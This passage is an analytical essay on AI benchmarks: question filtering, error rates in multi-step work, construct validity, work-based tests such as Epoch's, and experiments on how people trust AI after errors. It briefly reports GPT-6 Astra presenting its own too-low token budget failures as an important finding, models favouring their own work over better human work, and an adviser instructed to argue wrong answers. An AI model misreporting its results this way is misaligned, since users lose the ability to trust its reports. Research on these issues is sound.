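*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the very hard expert test described earlier, also includes only questions that leading models had failed. It appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, and Google DeepMind's exam takes its name from it.

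This filter was far stricter. If five models each get a question right 95% of the time, the rule for Humanity's First Exam, one failure in 20 runs, would keep that question with a probability of about 64%. A rule that all five models must fail it on one attempt each would keep it about once in three million cases. This difference helps explain why leading models score above 95% on single runs of Humanity's First Exam but started near zero on the other exam.

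GPT-4o scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam when the exam was released, according to the University of Sydney. This low score shows that the questions were hard for GPT-4o, but it does not measure how much expert knowledge the model had, because questions it could have answered were liable to be thrown out beforehand. If a model was used to filter the questions, its score would mainly reflect how often it answered a question correctly after failing it the first time.

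Later models' scores rose quickly from this artificially low start. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think held the record on February 12, 2026, with 48.4%, while human experts score about 90% in their own fields. The improvement is real, because the questions stayed the same, but a graph that begins at 2.7% makes the earlier models look more ignorant than they were.

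Renewing a test can hide progress in the same way. On September 17, 2026, the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam released a new edition of its continually updated version, replacing some easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that researchers will need such a version once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where the remaining errors come from faults in the test itself. Google DeepMind is running a contest until December 15 with $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise for people who find everyday questions that current models still fail. Winning entries are expected to shape future versions of Humanity's First Exam. If they do, scores could stay flat or fall while models improve, so comparing two models fairly would require testing them on the same version.

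### Consistency in automated work

Kelly and colleagues defend strict scoring because many automated, urgent or critical tasks are suitable for a language model only if people can be highly confident that it will complete them without failing. If a model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next, or solves one question and misses a close variant, users are unsure where they can rely on it.

Small error rates matter most when one step depends on another. In his report on the launch, Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single attempts can still fail most tasks with several steps. If errors are independent and the model can't recover from them, it will fail most tasks of 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or of 35 steps at 98%. An agent that handles invoices or edits software can easily take that many steps, so a 98% average would poorly describe how often it finishes the job.

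The argument is sound, but the error rates from Humanity's First Exam are wrong for it. They come from questions selected because they caused failures, and most steps in a real process are not like that. If the true error rate per step were 0.1%, the model would complete 50 steps without a mistake about 95% of the time. Real processes can also include checks. At a 4% error rate, a check that catches and corrects nine in ten errors would raise the chance of completing 50 steps without an uncorrected mistake from 13% to about 82%.

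How to check a model's answers depends on the kind of errors it makes. If its mistakes are scattered, running it three times and taking the majority answer will remove most of them. If it misreads the same kind of picture every time, all three runs will give the same wrong answer, and a person, a different model or a program has to do the check. Strict scores alone don't show which kind of error a model makes, but the separate results for each prompt and run do.

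Kelly and colleagues left out tools and multi-step tasks so that the scores would reflect the model alone. A company that wants to automate its own work can apply their method to a random sample of the requests it actually receives, testing each in a few natural variations and running it several times. A business that counts stock from photographs may find a failure rate as high as the exam's, while one that sorts written complaints may find a much lower rate.

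## What broad benchmarks measure and whether they predict usefulness

Defenders of broad benchmarks say that an average over hundreds of tasks is steadier than any single answer, and arithmetic supports this. They also say that the average better predicts how useful a model will be at work, but that claim needs evidence from actual work.

### What an average shows

A model that gets 450 of 500 questions right scores 90%, and each question counts for 0.2 percentage points. A different set of 500 similar questions would probably change the score by more than that. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, the square root in the interval formula given earlier. Here it is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

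Testers can compare two models more precisely on the same questions by comparing their answers question by question, as Evan Miller recommended in a 2024 paper on error bars for language model tests. Say a second model gets 458 right. If the testers treat the two scores as unrelated, the gap of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 1.8. But the models will agree on most questions. If only the second model was right on 24 of them and only the first on 16, the comparison depends on those 40 questions, and the standard error falls to about 1.3. That is still too large to show which model is better, but it would be small enough if the gap were three points.

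Suppose the first model then gets one more question of the same kind wrong. Its record changes from 450 out of 500 to 450 out of 501, and its score falls from 90% to 89.8%. A reader who already has the benchmark result learns almost nothing about the model's average from the new failure.

A single answer can be much stronger evidence about how a model handles one kind of question. If five of the benchmark's 500 questions depend on an object being in the right place, like the car at the car wash, a model that always fails them scores only one percentage point lower than a model that always gets them right. Having many questions makes the average steady, but it also hides a complete failure on a rare type. The benchmark has only five answers for that type, so a sixth adds a good deal of evidence, provided that nobody picked the question because the model was known to fail it.

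### Scores that rise and fall together

Benchmarks are more useful because a result in one subject carries over to others to a large extent. A model that scores higher in mathematics usually also scores higher in science and coding. When Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a large table of scores, a single dimension accounted for much of the variation between models. Statisticians call this a general factor, a term psychologists also use for the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

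Epoch combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A common way to build such an index is to give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then choose the values that best reproduce the observed scores with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises as models improve. This makes it possible to compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the group moved its index to a Bayesian model on November 4, 2026, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

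The same formula, applied to single questions with equal slopes, shows why a gotcha failure hardly affects an index. A wrong answer lowers the capability estimate in proportion to how likely the right answer was. Failing a question that the model had a 97% chance of getting right therefore counts about twice as much as failing one it had a 50% chance of getting right, and no failure can count for much more than that. The difference is negligible among thousands of other answers. But the calculation assumes that every question depends on the same ability. People who publish gotcha questions usually think theirs depend on a different one, and an index that assumes a single ability can't be used to test whether they're right.

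Even with a general factor, models rank differently in different subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest index score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who followed the overall ranking would therefore have picked the weaker model for software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on different tasks, where the newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

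There is also a less interesting reason why scores rise and fall together. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, much as older children are both taller and better at reading than younger ones. Height is a good predictor of reading ability across a whole school and a poor one within a single class. The effect on a benchmark can be large. Let r be the correlation between an index and usefulness across all models, and k the spread of index scores among the leading models as a fraction of the spread among all of them. If the relation is equally tight at every level, the correlation among the leading models is:

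rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = 0.9 and k = 1/5, this is about 0.38. So an index could be excellent for distinguishing a 2026 model from a 2024 model but help little in choosing between two models released in the same month.

The leading models' index scores are also close enough for ordinary revisions to matter. On October 23, 2026, *The Epoch Brief* listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Both had gained two or three points since Lee's comparison, about as much as the gap between them.

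A benchmark can rank models correctly and still give a poor idea of how far apart they are. Mantell and Stewart describe SpireClimb, a test in which models play the strategy video game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, the best models win more than 90% of their games, and GPT-6 Astra wins 98%, so they seem to have little room left to improve. At the highest difficulty, Astra wins 17% and GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, most of the other models win almost no games, and top human players win an estimated 85%. The choice of difficulty therefore changes how large the leaders' advantage over other models seems, and whether people seem to be behind the models or far ahead.

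### Whether a score measures the ability in its name

A benchmark can produce a stable average score and still measure the wrong thing, a problem known as poor construct validity. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that many relied on vague or disputed definitions of the ability they were meant to measure. Only about 16% used a statistical test to compare models.

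In *Line Goes Up?*, James Fodor, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, concludes that benchmark scores do not reliably indicate general cognitive ability. He compares models to people coached for an IQ test, whose scores rise but become worse predictors of how they will do on anything else. Developers can adapt a model to a test far more thoroughly than a coach can prepare a person. In one experiment he cites, extra training on the practice portions of some reading and question-answering benchmarks doubled models' scores, but training on some benchmarks lowered scores on others.

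He also cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to decide which models to adopt or how to develop them. Most doubted that the scores had much to do with their own tasks. One had looked through the questions in MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and called them "awful". These opinions about relevance don't show how well the scores would have predicted results in those people's organizations.

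Fodor's most interesting evidence comes from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Non-experts with unlimited internet access got 34%, where guessing would give 25%. Experts did four times as well as non-experts on the harder questions and twice as well on the easier ones, but language models scored about the same on both sets. Fodor infers that models answer the questions differently from people and may be relying on superficial clues.

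The first half of that inference is stronger than the second. Some questions may be hard for people because they require an obscure fact, and a model trained on most of the scientific literature may recall an obscure fact as easily as a familiar one. The result does show that testers cannot assume a question that is difficult for people is also difficult for models. The car wash question shows that they also cannot assume a question that is easy for people is easy for models.

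A similar objection to mathematics benchmarks is weaker now than when it was made. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level problems with numerical answers. Fodor accepted that people might need deep insight to solve them, but he considered it an open question whether models did, since a model gets credit for the right number however it found it. That was reasonable in early 2025. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier-Stokes problem, as described above, and nobody can guess a proof the way they might guess a number. Rising scores in mathematics did come before real achievements, though the same may not hold in fields where there is no proof to check.

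Fodor also cites a test in which language models beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. Other researchers then trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and these did slightly better than models trained on normal text. Fodor takes this as evidence that the models don't use the features of an article that a human reader would use. He is probably right, which makes the score poor evidence of human-like reading, but it could still be good evidence that the models can help a laboratory judge which experiment is likely to work.

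Fodor recommends adversarial tests instead, which researchers design to be hard for models. In one study, GPT-4 had to work out what a person with a false belief would think. It got nearly every answer right on some of the task's five variants and every answer wrong on two others. A benchmark with only the easier variants would have missed these failures. But Fodor's main complaint about benchmarks is that few of their developers have shown that a good score predicts good performance on tasks people care about. Adversarial tests need the same kind of evidence that a bad score predicts bad performance on those tasks.

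### Potemkin understanding

A deeper objection to using human exams on models is that those exams are designed to catch human misunderstandings. A driving test or a chemistry exam covers a small part of its subject, but it is informative because people misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways, and examiners have learned which questions expose them. A person who can explain a concept correctly can usually also use it. If models misunderstand in other ways, they can pass the exam without the understanding that a pass would indicate in a person.

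Marina Mancoridis and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and called the result "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have impressed Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then fills in a missing word in an ABAB poem with one that doesn't rhyme. Asked whether the finished lines rhyme, it says they don't.

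The researchers tested seven models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but even then they often made mistakes when they had to recognize, write or edit an example. A benchmark with only definition questions would therefore have overstated what these models could do.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and people can also define a sonnet without being able to write one. To judge how unusual the pattern is, we would need to know how often people show the same gap on the same tasks. The argument also applies mainly to tests that measure one thing in order to infer another. A benchmark that asks for a finished contract or spreadsheet of the kind an employer needs measures the product directly, so interpreting it doesn't require assuming that models misunderstand the way people do.

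### Benchmarks made from paid work

Several groups have built benchmarks of this kind. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them in February:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Office tasks from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
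| Origin of the tasks | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for models | Real freelance projects |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

In one task from OpenAI's GDPval, the model plays an account manager at a medical equipment maker and has to prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. One task in APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law. One project in the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features.

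The three percentages measure different things. For GDPval, experts compared the model's work with a professional's. They preferred the model's in 60% of cases and called it a tie in another 14%. The Remote Labor Index also uses human judges, who decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. On APEX-Agents, another model checks the answer against a list of required facts. Claude Opus 4.6 held the top score on both APEX-Agents (30%) and the Remote Labor Index (4%), so an estimate of the share of professional work it could do would depend on which benchmark was used.

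Some of the low scores may reflect short time limits and missing software. Models in the first round of the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the software that designers use, and in one setup Photoshop could not run. The organizers later extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still reached only 4%. This is the same problem as the auxiliary task demands discussed earlier, except that an actual workplace might also lack these tools.

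GDPval has the opposite weakness, because its instructions contain everything the model needs except facts it can find on the web, and the model produces one finished piece of work. Employees have to find out what a client wants, ask questions and revise. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds that experts in the same occupation may disagree about what work is typical. A camp director may spend most of the day on activities and equipment, while a recreation worker at a city community center schedules rooms and fills in forms.

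Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, mostly for isolated tasks that a person hands to an AI and then checks. The best result on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% at its launch, and by July 2026, according to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, was at 8.3%. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* lists three models between 66% and 68% on the legal tasks in APEX-Agents. Scores have risen together on benchmarks with quite different tasks and graders, which would be unlikely if each increase merely reflected training for that one test.

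Choosing which work to include in such a benchmark is partly a matter of taste. GDPval's occupations come from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Kan and colleagues consider this a mistake, and they criticize Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that tries to cover the whole economy, for the same reason. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in fields where a strong model is worth its price. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. An investor in AI companies might well prefer GDPx, but a city council would learn more from GDPval and would be wrong to assume that the top model on GDPx is the best one for its staff.

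The scoring rule matters just as much. Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase test requires models to sort through thousands of untidy files, weigh conflicting demands and produce a complicated document. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the grading criteria than any other model tested, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. For example, on a task with 20 independent criteria, a model that meets each one 84% of the time will meet all 20 only about 3% of the time. Which figure better reflects that model's usefulness depends on how quickly a person can find and fix the three or so faults in a typical document.

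Most of these scores also leave out time and money. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. Someone waiting for the result might care more about saving roughly 35 minutes than about the seven-point difference in score.

### Models as new employees at Epoch

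Epoch AI has argued for a simpler kind of test, in which AI attempts tasks that people at an organization do regularly and the test is repeated as models improve. Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

The group then expanded the idea. In the design Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and planning of experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

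Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. They call this "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

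One of the mistakes shows why a percentage can mislead here. GPT-6 Astra designed a small experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. That made the report's main conclusion wrong, even if everything else in it was correct.

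The 65% also understates progress in one respect. The researchers removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. If a test drops tasks once a model can do them, models will keep failing it even as AI takes over more of the work. The filter used for Humanity's First Exam has a similar effect.

A second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested these two models and four others, and again none met the standard on any task. The two roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. When they judged finished work, they preferred their own to better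 work by people.

The 17-point gap is a reason not to choose between top models by their index scores, but the test is small. If it had 11 tasks, as in October, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about zero to 34 points. The result also comes from one employer whose work is mostly research and charts. On GDPx, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

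Epoch's index and its work test match more closely when the models being compared differ more in ability. In October, the models with freely available weights, which trail the leaders on benchmarks, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. This is consistent with a correlation that is high overall but low among the leaders.

### Research and software development

OpenAI's September 2026 report on how its own researchers use AI agents found that the agents had become better at longer and more complicated tasks. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Tasks that needed help count as successes for a researcher who saved most of a day, but not for someone who wants to know whether the agent could have done the job alone.

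The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's charts of success rates leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. With 60 successes, 20 failures and 20 uncertain cases, the charts would show a success rate of 75%, although the true rate could be between 60% and 80%. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the available computing power had grown too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

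Models did worse on an open-ended research task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing, their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The test covers only one technique, and inventing one as good would be hard for anyone. Still, the same kind of system does well when a program can score each attempt, and this contrast fits Epoch's finding that models are weaker at work that requires judging what is worth doing.

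METR, an organization that evaluates what AI systems can do, tried to express benchmark results in a more meaningful unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds on about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This is easier to picture than a score on an index, but the paper begins by saying that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". Later that year, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) still listed the relation between scores and real abilities among the things METR wanted to understand better. By November 2026, METR thought that the abilities needed for AI research were also becoming harder to measure, as shown by the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities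 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The best way to find out whether a tool is useful is to assign it at random and measure the difference. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterward they believed it had shortened the work by 20%, but the tasks with AI actually took 19% longer.

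At the time, models already scored impressively on coding benchmarks. Those scores may still have been accurate, because they measured whether a model could solve a problem by itself, while the trial measured whether it helped an expert in a familiar project. The programmers' own impressions were no better a guide to whether the tools helped. The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result can't be applied to current ones. METR (2026) has since collected new data on how AI speeds up developers, but by then some programmers were reluctant to do tasks without AI. That makes a randomized comparison harder to run and the size of the gain harder to estimate.

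### Compared with gotcha questions

This evidence moderately supports the view that broad benchmarks predict usefulness when the models being compared have very different scores. Models that score higher on general tests have also done better on freelance projects, legal work and Epoch's tasks. Support is much weaker for using benchmarks to choose between two leading models with similar scores. It is even weaker for using them to predict how well a model will perform in absolute terms, since a model can beat professionals on one work benchmark and fail nearly every project on another.

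It is harder to establish whether benchmarks predict usefulness better than gotcha questions do, because these studies weren't designed to compare the two. There are good reasons to expect that they do. Hundreds of answers give more information than one, and a work benchmark contains tasks that resemble the job.

The two models in Hong's November test allow a small direct comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra was 19 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, but 17 points behind on Epoch's work tasks. Choosing by the exam's easy questions would therefore have meant picking the worse model for Epoch's work, and the index gave no reason to prefer either. But Astra did better on GDPx, as the easy questions would have predicted. One pair of models can't settle the matter, and Humanity's First Exam is a large set of questions, mostly about pictures, so these results may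 not apply to a single text question.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, gives another reason to expect less from gotcha questions than before, though he overstates it. After trying Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its unevenness was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and had become harder to describe. Epoch's examples fit this, since a cluttered chart or a misread experiment is a failure of judgment that no one-line riddle would reveal. But the same model still made simple errors in Humanity's First Exam, where it failed about a quarter of the question families at least once in 16 tries.

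A proper comparison would need a few dozen models from the same year, so that general progress doesn't by itself produce a correlation between scores and usefulness. Each model would take a broad benchmark and several hundred gotcha questions, then do a random sample of tasks for several employers, who would judge the work without knowing which model produced it. Researchers could then check which score better predicted the judgments, and whether adding the gotcha score improved on predictions from the benchmark score alone. The gotcha score might help little in predicting the average quality of the work but a lot in predicting how often a model makes a mistake that no employee would make, so the employers would have to record both.

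## How people judge a system after seeing it fail

Most people who see a screenshot of a model recommending a walk to the car wash will never test the model themselves. They judge the whole system from one wrong answer, and some then decide whether to use it for unrelated work. Since 2024, economists and computer scientists have run experiments on this kind of inference.

### Why the step works for people

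When a person fails an easy task, it is usually reasonable to infer that they will fail harder ones, because human abilities are correlated. An adult who can't add 17 and 25 will probably fail at algebra too. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) calls this way of thinking an "Ability Model", in which the chance of success rises with a person's ability in a subject and falls with the difficulty of the task.

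Suppose a strong student fails an easy sum 1% of the time and a hard problem 40% of the time, while a weak student fails them 30% and 90% of the time. A teacher who starts out thinking that a new student is equally likely to be weak or strong can apply Bayes' rule to a single answer:

| What the student does | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Probability that the student is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
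| Fails the easy sum | 1% | 30% | 97% |
| Fails the hard problem | 40% | 90% | 69% |
| Solves the easy sum | 99% | 70% | 41% |
| Solves the hard problem | 60% | 10% | 14% |

Failing an easy question and passing a hard one are the two most informative results, but only if the questions are easy or hard for whoever is answering them. Dreyfuss and Raux found that questions people found easy were not especially easy for ChatGPT. They collected 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. It missed around 20% of the questions at every level of human difficulty, so for a system like this, missing a question that people find easy is no worse a sign than missing one they find hard.

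### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Dreyfuss and Raux then had 911 people predict how likely ChatGPT was to get various questions right, and paid them for accuracy. Another 222 people made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person. For each 10-percentage-point increase in a question's difficulty for people, their predictions fell by nearly 7 points for a person and about 3 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, although it did about equally well on both. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for people also makes it hard for AI.

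Next, participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers and revised their prediction for a different, difficult question. The estimates imply that a failure on an easy question lowered their confidence by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, compared with about 11 points for a human test-taker. A success on a hard question raised their confidence by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, compared with about 16 points for a human.

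In a further experiment, participants chose whether a person or an AI should answer each question. People answered 78% of the easy questions and 23% of the hard ones correctly, while the AI answered 66% of both correctly, so the best plan was to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants made 60 practice choices, saw the result of each, and then assigned 10 questions of each type. When the AI had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, 34% of participants gave it all the questions. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", 15% did.

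With the human-like presentation, 55% of people chose the best plan, compared with 73% with the black box. This difference is less certain than the first result. It comes from 117 people who knew which questions were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level. In an earlier sample of 309 people who did not know this, the black box again made people less likely to give the AI everything, but no more likely to choose the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which questions were hard for people.

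### The parenting chatbot

For a more realistic test, Dreyfuss and Raux used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. A user who asks which car seat to buy might get either advice on where in the car to install it or a comparison of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

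The researchers labeled about 2,200 real conversations and selected five pairs. In each pair, users had asked Dewey the same thing and received answers that other parents rated equally useless, but one mistake was much more understandable than the other. The researchers then showed each of 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. The bad answers were the understandable ones for 451 participants and the strange ones for the other 454.

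The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second had used it. These percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on the choice of link.

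Both groups judged the same chatbot, so its quality can't explain why their opinions differed. Most of Dewey's answers are useful. The experiment also shows that a mistake no sensible person would make can put people off, even if the question isn't easy. Gotcha failures are worth sharing for the same reason.

### The human generalization function

People who use a general-purpose model have to guess how far a result in one subject carries over to others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Each survey participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers use the term "human generalization function" for the rule that turns the observed answer into the new estimate.

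The questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a set chosen to be difficult for language models. With more than 16,000 questions, there were far too many pairs to test, and most random pairs didn't change people's estimates. The researchers therefore collected data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

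The predictions were tested on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that had changed most people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT picked out the one that changed them about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the observed answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's generalizations are therefore fairly predictable. For example, a wrong chemistry answer tends to affect expectations about metabolism, but a right answer about a television comedy doesn't affect expectations about arithmetic. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's estimates in 46% of random pairs, and a right answer in 32%. A right answer to a basic question about color should barely affect expectations about difficult chemistry, but a wrong one should lower them.

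Vafa and colleagues then checked whether these expectations would lead people to use a model where it works. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for each question is:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The score rewards confidence when the model is right and doubt when it is wrong, with α as the weight on avoiding wrong answers. A person who follows this score should rely on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers divided each model's average score by the highest possible average, so results range from 0 to 1.

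Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where the much weaker Alpaca had the best (0.392). This may be because a strong model's right answers make people too confident about its other answers. In a hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model succeed may trust it with all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, while the user of the weaker model sticks to arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The stronger model still gives more right answers, so whether it is worse depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

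The reversal in the real data is small. If GPT-4 got about three quarters of the questions right, its scores imply that people's average confidence was about 63% on the questions it got wrong. For Alpaca the figure is about 61%. A two-point gap, estimated from 500 pairs per model, is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. GPT-4's scores also imply confidence of about 63% on the questions it got right, so seeing a single answer hardly helped people predict where it would fail.

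There are other reasons for caution. The confidence figures are BERT's predictions of what people would think, and nobody in the study used a model for real work. Participants also didn't know which model they were judging, and someone who knew the answer came from Alpaca would probably have been less confident from the start.

### Evidence that easy failures do no extra harm

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found no clear difference in how much failures on easy and hard tasks discouraged people from using an AI tool, though they had expected failures on easy tasks to discourage people more. In their experiment, 577 American adults watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new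 diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

Participants bid less after seeing more failures, with an average of 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. The average was 23 cents when the failures were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the observed success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents per diagram, so bids fell much less than its value did. Bids were also too low after a single failure, though participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their ability to do so.

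Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn, just as nobody distrusts a calculator for being unable to talk. Their participants saw all ten attempts and a summary, so they could work out which diagrams the tool got wrong. A reader who sees one viral failure cannot learn a pattern from it, so the parenting experiment is probably a better guide to how that reader will react.

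People also differ widely in how much trust they lose after seeing a system fail. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encountering hallucinations had not changed their trust in language models, while 20% reported a small loss and 31% a significant one. Some had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, and one of them wrote that they now had even less trust.

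In four experiments, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people generalized from one AI's error to other AI systems more than they generalized from a comparable human error to other people, apparently because they believed that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. But models scored very differently on the same questions in the paired test CORE-100, so one model's failure is a poor guide to whether another will fail.

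### Errors that people don't notice

Seeing a mistake can make people too suspicious of a system, but in ordinary use they often can't spot the mistake, because they ask about things they don't know. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI adviser, and could change their answers. The researchers had instructed the adviser to always argue for the right answer with some participants and always for a wrong answer with others.

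When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the reliable adviser's answer 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two advisers were about equally persuasive. Trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, sometimes slowly. In the first experiment, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the last conversation was about a question the participant had been unsure about. After the adviser had been wrong in four conversations in a row, 61% of participants still accepted its answer.

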